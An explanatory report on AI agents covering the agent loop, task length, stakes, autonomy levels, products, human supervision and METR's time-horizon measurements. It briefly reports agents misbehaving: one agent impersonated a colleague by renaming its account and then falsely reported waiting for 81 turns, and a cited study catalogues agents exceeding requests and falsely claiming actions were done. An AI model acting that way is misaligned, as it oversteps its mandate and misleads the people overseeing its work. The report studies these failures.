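# AI Agents for Short, Low-Stakes Tasks and for Long, High-Stakes Ones: What Separates Them

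## How an AI agent works and what makes a task long or high-stakes

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. The loop continues until the model finishes the task or something stops it. A language model by itself can only produce text, but when software connects it to a web browser, a company's order records or a computer's command line, it can look things up, edit files, send messages and move money.

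The word "agent" covers systems of very different sizes. One agent reads a complaint and drafts an answer in under a minute, while in 2026 a team of agents worked for 11 days on a single mathematical proof. The word also has no agreed definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its models, counts as an agent any AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code. The narrower definition, which requires the loop, is more useful for comparing short tasks with long ones, because much of the difficulty of long tasks comes from results that feed into later choices.

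### One pass through the loop

In a hypothetical example, an online shop has an agent that drafts replies to refund requests, and a clerk reads each draft and decides whether to send it. A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund.

The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, first assembles the model's input, the prompt. The prompt contains the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and a description of each tool. Tools are the kinds of action the model may request, which here are looking up an order, opening the refund policy and saving a draft. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which either requests a tool or writes a final message. Here it requests the customer's order. The harness runs the lookup, since the model can't access the shop's records itself, then adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends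 the whole prompt to the model again. Now that it has the delivery date, the model requests the refund policy. On the next pass it asks the harness to save a draft, and on the last it writes a short note that the draft is ready. The note contains no tool request, so the loop ends.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A typical tool there is a command that runs on the programmer's machine, and the main product is often edited code. In Codex, too, a message to the user ends the loop and hands back control. The loop itself does not check that the work is right. The agent depends for that on what its tools return, such as the output of a test, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* treats such "ground truth" at each step as crucial. A harness can also stop a run for reasons that have little to do with the task, such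 as reaching a maximum number of passes.

Every pass makes the prompt longer, and the prompt has to fit in the model's context window. This is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call, input and output together. The refund agent will never come near the limit, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, as Bolin points out, and can exhaust the window. Codex deals with this by compaction. Past a certain threshold, the harness replaces the accumulated history with a much shorter list of items that represents it. The agent can then continue, but with less detail about what has happened so far.

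So an agent's performance depends heavily on its harness, the software around the model, and a result for an agent is always a result for the model and harness together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. According to the survey, measuring how much of the ability comes from the model and how much from the harness is still an open problem.

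The loop dates back to at least 2022. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate written reasoning with actions such as Wikipedia searches. They capped its runs at five or seven steps because more steps did not improve the results. AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop with a broad goal and little supervision. It became popular but was also known for getting stuck.

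### Chatbots, workflows and agents

The shop could use the same language model in other ways. As a chatbot, the model only writes a polite reply when the clerk asks for one. The clerk does the rest of the work, including finding the order, reading the policy and pasting both into the chat.

A workflow has a fixed sequence of steps that a programmer wrote in advance. For example, the program sends each incoming message to the model for sorting, fetches the order if the message is a refund request, sends the order and policy to the model, and stores the draft. The model carries out some of these steps but cannot add any. If the customer forgot the order number, the workflow fails unless the programmer planned for that case. An agent could search by the customer's email address instead, because in an agent the model decides which tool to use next and when the job is done. Anthropic makes the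 same distinction, defining workflows as systems that follow predefined code paths and agents as systems in which the model directs its own process.

Anthropic recommends the simplest system that does the job and warns that letting the model decide what to do brings higher costs and compounding errors. It finds workflows more predictable for well-defined tasks, and agents more suitable when the number of steps can't be predicted. A workflow may well be enough for routine refund replies. An agent is better suited to finding the cause of a fault in a large program, since each discovery changes what to look at next.

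Task length, stakes, and the agent's autonomy are three further properties that product descriptions tend to conflate. An "autonomous agent for complex work" might handle long tasks, handle high-stakes tasks, or act with little supervision, without doing the other two.

### Length

There are at least four ways to measure the length of an agent's task: the steps the agent takes, the tokens it uses, the elapsed time, and the time a skilled person would need for the same job. These measures can give very different results.

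An agent can take many steps on a short task, so the number of steps is a poor measure of a task's length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. Instead of finding Turner, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for an answer. The run took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes.

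Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon, or length, that a task requires from the horizon of an agent's actual run. An agent that fails repeatedly can take eighty operations to do a task that requires twenty, and a better agent will often take fewer. The number of hours or steps an agent kept going is therefore weak evidence of its ability unless we also know what the task required.

Token counts have a similar weakness. Runs on Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens, though the decisions are simple. Clock time depends on how fast the computers are, how many agents work side by side, how long the agent waits for other people or systems, and whether users interrupt.

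A task's length can mean how long the agent runs or how long a person would need to do the same work, and the two can differ enough to cause confusion. Anthropic measured how long the model in Claude Code, its coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was around 45 seconds, and only about one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than roughly 42 minutes. At about the same time, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic measured running time in daily use, while METR's estimate is based on how demanding tasks are for people.

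METR measures task length in human working time because that doesn't depend on the agent's speed. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the task length, in expert working time, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed at a given rate, such as 50%. METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long an AI can work independently. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write code in one go. A task that takes an expert two hours may take an agent well under an hour.

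Human working time is a good measure of a task's length only when the parts of the task depend on each other. METR explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people (or a thousand copies of a model) could solve them at the same time without talking to each other. METR contrasts this with repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers what came before can understand.

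This is close to Wang and colleagues' definition. They consider a task long when its outcome depends on keeping track of information, respecting the dependencies between its parts, or recovering from errors over many interactions, and they hold that no single number of steps makes a task long. Chen and colleagues define length more simply, as the number of sequential decisions a task requires. Their definition is easier to measure, but it ignores how much each decision depends on earlier ones, which seems to be what separates a day of refund replies from a day of debugging. The definition by dependence is therefore more informative, but it sets no threshold, so people will disagree about cases in the middle.

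Chen and colleagues also warn against two related terms, neither of which describes a task. "Long context" describes a model with a large context window, and "long-term memory" describes a system that keeps information from one step or session to a later one. A harness can handle a long task with a small window by summarising as it goes, at some risk of losing something that matters, and a system with a very large window may still keep nothing from earlier sessions.

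### Stakes

The stakes of a task are how much harm a failed run can do and how reversible that harm is. They depend as much on where the agent works as on what it does. The same command to delete a table of salaries is harmless in a test copy of a database but causes a serious incident in the live one.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, gives two examples from industry. A coding agent that commits changes to a version-controlled repository leaves the earlier version in place, so its work counts as reversible. An agent that sends control commands to a chemical process has no earlier version to restore.

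A run can be high-stakes even when nearly all of its steps are low-risk. An agent might make several thousand harmless lookups and then one payment, so judging the run by its average step can be badly misleading. Anthropic classed 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls from its customers as irreversible, including, for example, an email to a customer. That figure covers single calls because Anthropic could not see how they combined into whole runs.

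### Autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. It describes five roles for the user, ordered from the least agent autonomy to the most. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences when the agent asks. An approver is involved only in certain cases, such as risky actions. An observer watches and can do little except stop the agent.

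On this view, developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. They can require a very capable agent to ask before each action, or let a weak one run unattended if its job is narrow enough. Zheng and colleagues compare this to a company requiring an employee to get a signature before doing something the employee could do alone. They rate what an agent can do and what it may do on separate scales, with the first setting only an upper limit on the second. In practice, the two are still mixed up. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and a high score on those does not show a buyer how often an agent will stop and ask.

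Autonomy and stakes also vary separately in actual use. Anthropic had its model Claude score tool calls for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Routine checks of a computer system's health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The exact scores are not very reliable, because they are a model's estimates and some of the actions may have been simulations, but the difference between the two groups is large enough that the contrast still holds.

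The properties do influence one another. A person who approves each action can catch harm before it happens, which lowers the stakes of leaving the rest of the work to the agent. Approving every action becomes less practical as the number of actions grows, so users are under pressure to grant more autonomy on long tasks, whether or not the agent has proved reliable.

### Four tasks compared

The refund agent rates low on length, autonomy and stakes. It needs three tool calls, no step depends on anything older than a minute, and nothing reaches the customer until the clerk approves it. A bad draft wastes some of the clerk's time, or costs the shop the price of a kettle if the clerk misses the error. If the shop let the agent send its replies directly, autonomy would rise sharply and the stakes would rise a little, but the length would stay the same.

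A second invented example is long and high-stakes. An agent has three weeks to move a company with 600 employees to a new payroll supplier. It exports salaries, tax codes, bank details and leave balances from the old system and converts them to the new supplier's format. It writes to employees whose records have gaps. It runs both systems in parallel, compares the payslips, and then orders the first real payment. The payroll manager reads a progress report once a week and otherwise leaves the agent alone. Much of the three weeks is waiting, and the same job might take an experienced person 80 hours of work, but the steps depend on each other throughout. If the agent misreads a tax code in the first week, the error may only show up in the third, when an employee is paid the wrong amount.

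Long tasks can have low stakes. The clearest example is Anthropic's use of dozens of Claude agents to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The job took 11 days, though people had expected it to take years. The agents used about six billion output tokens and proved the 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. Some of the work could be divided among agents working at once, but the theorems built on one another, and the first attempts failed after the agents lost track of the state of the project. The task was therefore long both in human working time and in how much its steps depended on one another.

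Failure would have wasted computing time and little else, because Lean rejects faulty steps and a failed attempt changes nothing in the outside world. According to Lean's language reference, however, Lean's check is meaningful only if the formal statement of the theorem matches what people intend by it. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that its statement matched the one in the standard library of Lean mathematics.

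A task can also be short but high-stakes. Suppose an agent pays a supplier's €400,000 invoice by bank transfer, using an account number from an email. This takes one tool call and a few seconds, but if the email came from a fraudster, the money may be lost permanently.

| Task | Length | Stakes | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a refund reply (invented) | Short: three tool calls | Low: a clerk's time or the price of a kettle | Low: the clerk sends every reply |
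| Moving a payroll to a new supplier (invented) | Long: three weeks, about 80 hours of human work | High: wrong pay and tax for 600 people | High: one progress report a week |
| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Long: 11 days, years of expected human work | Low: wasted computing | High: occasional instructions |
| Paying one large invoice (invented) | Short: one tool call | High: €400,000, perhaps beyond recovery | Depends on whether a person confirms the payment |

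The last property in the table is the easiest of the three to change. A company can add a confirmation step to a single transfer in an afternoon, and the person confirming it only has to compare one account number with one invoice. The company can also require a manager to release the payment file in the payroll move, but the manager would have to check 600 payslips to find the wrong tax code, which was entered two weeks earlier.

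## What agents on the market do and how far they are left alone

Companies sell agents mainly for four kinds of work: programming, customer service and other business processes, using websites, and general office work. Programming is by far the largest. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in the customer traffic Anthropic sampled for its study of agent autonomy, and no other field exceeded a few per cent.

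### What the products do unaided

A coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex takes a request in ordinary language, reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and returns the changes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and uses a model to classify the decisions in each. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions on how to do it. A typical session had about four user prompts, each leading to around ten actions, such as opening a file or running a command. The study leaves out runs with no user present, which are a substantial share of all activity, so it understates how much these agents do alone.

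Some companies leave agents alone for hours. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a team at Adobe whose agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and teams at Nuro whose research agents work overnight. In both cases, engineers review the finished changes. Anthropic chose which customers to present, so these examples show that such use is possible but are little evidence of how common it is.

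People also use coding agents for work other than coding. According to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, and data analysis was its fastest-growing use among office workers. OpenAI reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users asked Codex to do at least one task that would take a person over an hour, but this figure doesn't measure whether Codex completed those tasks.

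Agents for customer service, sales and other business processes usually come as part of a larger platform, such as Salesforce's Agentforce or HubSpot's Breeze. An employee sets up the agent on a visual canvas, choosing what it may do and which events start it. A new email or a changed customer record can then start it with nobody present.

Browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, click, type and move between web pages for the user. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, reports that consumers' agents already do research, fill in forms and make complaints, but pay for things on their own only "at the margins". General office agents combine several of these abilities. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot Tasks, Perplexity's Computer, which coordinates 19 models, and OpenClaw, an open-source harness that works with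 any model.

### Agent washing

Agent washing means selling chatbots or scripted automation as agents. Scripted automation sold this way may still be useful, but it will fail in cases its programmers did not foresee.

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell "agentic AI" actually did. IT Brew's *How to shop for software in the era of agent-washing* (2025) reported that by November Gartner was calling agent washing, the practice of marketing other products as agents, "commonplace". The estimate is too old to describe the market of late 2026, but complaints about agent washing have continued. In May 2026 Gartner warned buyers of supply chain planning software about it, and in September Constellation Research's *Agentic AI Washing* (2026) rated Oracle's databases against a checklist for it.

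Vendors disagree about what an agent is. Rijo (2026) points out in *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* that the marketing software company Klaviyo includes human sign-off in its definition, while a guide from Amazon leaves it out. Two vendors can therefore both honestly call their products agents even if those products need very different amounts of supervision.

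*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, offers a more practical test. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own, work towards a general goal without step-by-step instructions, choose its own tools, change things on a computer as well as read them, and adapt to new tasks. The researchers rejected 65 of 95 candidates, but the criteria also excluded specialised and unreleased products, so that figure doesn't show how many were relabelled chatbots. A buyer can test a product for most of the required abilities in an afternoon, with a few requests that the vendor did not prepare.

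A product that asks permission before every action can pass this test, as long as the model chooses which action to ask about. How often it asks reflects how autonomous it is.

### Real products on the autonomy scale

Scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. ARC adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which run from the user as operator (level 1) to the user as observer (level 5).

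To show that a developer can choose the level, Feng and colleagues use the same agent, with the same model and tools, at all five levels. The user asks it for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on demand. At level 2, the two divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3, the agent does most of the work but asks which literature to explore further. At level 4, it interrupts the user only when it needs something like a password or approval of the report's format. At level 5, it delivers the finished report, and the user's only control is an emergency off-switch.

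The table gives levels for some real products. Feng and colleagues assigned their levels as of June 2025, and Staufer and colleagues as of December 2025.

| Product | Level | Placed by |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot (assistant) | 1 | Feng and colleagues |
| OpenAI Operator (browser agent) | 2 | Feng and colleagues |
| GitHub Copilot's agent, Replit Agent (coding) | 3 | Feng and colleagues |
| Devin (coding) | 4 | Feng and colleagues |
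| ChatGPT Agent (chat with tools) | 2 to 4 | Staufer and colleagues |
| Perplexity Comet (browser agent) | 4 to 5 | Staufer and colleagues |
| HubSpot Breeze (business processes) | 1 to 3 during set-up, 5 when events trigger it | Staufer and colleagues |

The autonomy of many products varies with how people use them. ChatGPT Agent may answer one question directly and act on websites for the next request, although it requires the user's confirmation before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Breeze requires approval of actions by default, but the customer can set up background jobs that run without approval.

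These placements are informed judgements based on public material. Neither group measured how often the products stopped to ask. Feng and colleagues propose measuring this with what they call an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person gradually gives it more help, starting with simple approvals, until it reaches that rate. The agent's autonomy level is set by the least help it needs to get there.

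### What developers disclose

The AI Agent Index also records what the public can find out about each product. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight pieces of information about safety and evaluation for each of 30 agents, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items. The share missing was highest for business agents (66%) and browser agents (60%), the two groups that run with the least supervision, and was 44% for chat-based agents. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight points.

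The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no internal safety results. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. Evaluating the underlying model is not enough, because the harness determines which tools the model can use and when it has to ask for permission. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run on their own, including Breeze, had no documented way to do so.

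A developer may have run the tests or included a stop button without documenting it. The researchers asked every company for corrections, but only four replied with substantive comments. A buyer without this documentation would have to run its own tests or take the vendor's word. The Index describes products as they were at the end of 2025, and at least one has since changed how it seeks approval.

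### How people supervise agents

At the time of Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they had changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of the agent's turns (the stretches of work between one prompt and the next), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each step in advance and start watching for trouble instead. This fits both trends, though experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

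People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These figures do not show whether it asked at the right moments.

Among Anthropic's other customers, people were less involved in harder tasks. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

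By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission checks switched off. When users did see permission prompts, they approved 97% of them, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. The high approval rate is partly justified because most prompts concern routine commands, but Anthropic suspects that many people also click through out of habit. In August it changed the default for individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which a separate classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

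Interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) point to similar influences. How closely people watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how tired they were, and how much time they had.

Users can also trust agents too much. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used 163,487 Reddit posts to classify how agents depart from what users expect, such as by exceeding the request or falsely reporting an action as done. They then asked 73 experienced users to rate these failures. Users rated the more severe failures as harder to notice, and people who had never experienced a given failure thought it harder to notice than those who had. These are opinions from a small group, but they suggest that a user who has seen no problems may have missed some.

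### Autonomy in use and ability

An agent's autonomy in daily use is therefore weak evidence of what its model can do. When Claude Code's default changed in August 2026, users who had never touched the settings went from approving every action to approving very few, and the change required no new model.

Agents also do more per prompt when the user knows the task well. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, a prompt from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, and a prompt from a novice to about five. Much of that gap reflects differences in the work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up its five-point scale of expertise came with 9% more actions, or roughly 40% more from novice to expert.

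Workplaces differ even more. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI and outside academics, found that about two thirds of users in organisations other than OpenAI never ran two agents at once during a week in June 2026. At OpenAI, where staff know the tools well and face no usage limits, the figure was 11%. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's ability mattered, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to cost, skill or type of work, but none of these is part of the model's ability.

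Anthropic claims there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One piece of evidence is that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, whereas new models would be expected to cause jumps. The stretches then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled, so the measure also depends on who is using the product. The claim is plausible for programming, where tests expose many mistakes, but much less secure for law, medicine or finance, where results can take a lot of effort to check. Anthropic acknowledges that trust may grow more slowly in those fields.

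A company may have good reasons to restrict a capable agent, including the harm a rare mistake could do or the lack of anyone to review the work. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of large organisations will demote or withdraw autonomous agents because of gaps in governance that they discover only after an incident. In its view, failures are most likely where an organisation does not distinguish an agent's abilities from its access.

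## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

Daily use is a poor guide to ability, so evaluators test agents on tasks of known length and record which ones the agents complete. METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), is based on such tests. METR has since revised both the tasks and the calculation.

METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has been unusually influential. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that The New York Times compared it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They add that it encouraged public figures, including Senator Bernie Sanders, to call for slower AI development. The numbers on the chart are statistical estimates, and some are much more certain than others.

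### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks. The suite it used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest somewhat under 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If three people finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth fails, the task's human time is 60 minutes, because failed attempts don't count. According to Nguyen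 and Fithian, METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, the agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, within a limit on tokens and time. The runs are independent, so the agent carries nothing over from one to the next. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of cheating in the runs, and human reviewers decide whether to change any scores. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

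The agent will usually pass most of the short tasks and fail most of the long ones. METR summarises this pattern with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% to near 0% as the logarithm of human time increases. With a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. The formula that METR uses can be written like this:

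p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates for each agent. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty versions of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

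The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives h × (1/4)^(1/β). The table shows what the formula predicts for two invented agents, both with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Human time for the task | Success with β = 1 | Success with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |
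| 32 hours | 6% | 20% |

The first agent has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and the second 7.5 minutes. The second is better at very long tasks and worse at short ones, but the two would tie in a ranking by 50% horizon alone. Real models can also have a large gap between the two horizons. In March 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

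METR chose the logistic curve because it is convenient and fits reasonably well. The curve does not explain why agents fail. The simplest explanation, a constant chance of failure for each minute of work, would produce a differently shaped curve.

METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon by repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. The range that contains 95% of the results is the confidence interval. For recent models this interval is very wide, because few tasks are long enough to show where these models begin to fail.

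### What the number does not mean

The time horizon does not measure how long an agent runs or what share of jobs it can do, nor does it mean the agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. In METR's example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

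Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite. When a model attempted the same task several times, the runs all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent and succeeded at the rate METR's curve predicts, the figure would be about 60%. A second attempt is therefore less useful than a 50% success rate suggests. A company that wants to use an agent for one kind of two-hour job needs to know whether the agent nearly always or almost never finishes it, and the average across METR's suite won't show this.

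An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of someone's job. METR's experts come to each task with little or no background, like a freelancer or a new employee. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster, so METR thinks its human times are probably too long by the standard of ordinary work. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear criteria for success, no dependence on other people, and results that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result rather than using an automatic score.

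METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a figure for software is weak evidence about bookkeeping or law. The difference appears to be large even inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that estimates extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure at 80% success and 41 times Google's.

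The time horizon also doesn't account for stakes. METR scores each run as a pass or a failure, so an agent that stops and reports that it is stuck gets the same score as one that deletes the project's files. For high-stakes work, a buyer would want to know the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish this figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. For the first invented agent in the table, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 73 seconds. That estimate is unreliable because real agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the logistic curve doesn't represent such failures well.

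### Results from 2025 to late 2026

The 2025 paper reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, had a horizon of just under one hour. Both results are now out of date, but the seven-month figure still appears in many forecasts.

The suite needed longer tasks as models improved. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also rewrote or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The estimates for existing models changed, mostly because of chance and the new mix of tasks. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

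Because recent models moved up and older ones moved down, growth since 2023 looked faster on the new suite.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures for the whole period agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. The table also shows that the doubling time depends more on the chosen starting year than on the change of suite. Horizons become about 3.6 times as long in a year if they double every 196 days, and about 17 times as long if they double every 89 days, so a quoted doubling time is hard to interpret without the period it covers.

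Models soon caught up with the longer suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes predicting in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra advises against taking the 12 hours literally, since the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The results on the longest tasks are easier to interpret. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and it solved four of those reliably.

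When a model can solve most of the longest tasks, there are few failures to use in estimating its limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite. A figure such as 20 hours from that period is best read as meaning that the model's limit is probably beyond what most of the tasks can measure.

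METR published a new version on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports its results for publicly available models. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, which is close to METR's earlier estimate for models since 2023 but much shorter than the seven months in the 2025 paper.

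The new figure fits continued exponential growth, but even if that growth continues, a forecast for a year ahead can be far off because it is very sensitive to the exact doubling time. A doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies horizons by about ten in a year. If the true doubling time were five months, they would grow about fivefold, and if it were two months, 64-fold.

For individual models, Faisal again cites The Information, which reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably with a 50% success rate. The claim is third-hand but plausible, since it fits the earlier trend and the longer suite can now measure tasks of that length. The November update also tested models on work that requires judgement, and they did worse on it than on tasks with checkable answers.

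### How much depends on the tasks and the curve

In a March 2026 analysis of its own time horizon estimates, METR judged that the largest source of uncertainty was which tasks were in the suite. Tasks differ in topic and messiness as well as length, and the suite has so few long ones that a handful can change the result substantially. METR estimated that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

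Claude Opus 4.6 is a clear example. About 15% of the tasks in METR's suite were public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. When METR left these tasks out, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed every run. METR considered the scores legitimate because Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks and Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar tasks elsewhere. Even so, a suite without those five tasks would have given Opus 4.6 a much lower horizon.

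The shape of the curve can also have odd effects. METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model appeared to have passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve generally has to become flatter to fit a few failures on very easy tasks, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

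METR then tried several other curves. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the calculation used one slope for all models rather than one for each. Most of the alternative estimates still fell inside the published confidence intervals, partly because those intervals are wide.

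METR also found that, until 3 March 2026, its fitting procedure mistakenly included an extra term that made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the term lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so a chart saved before that date may show different figures for the same models.

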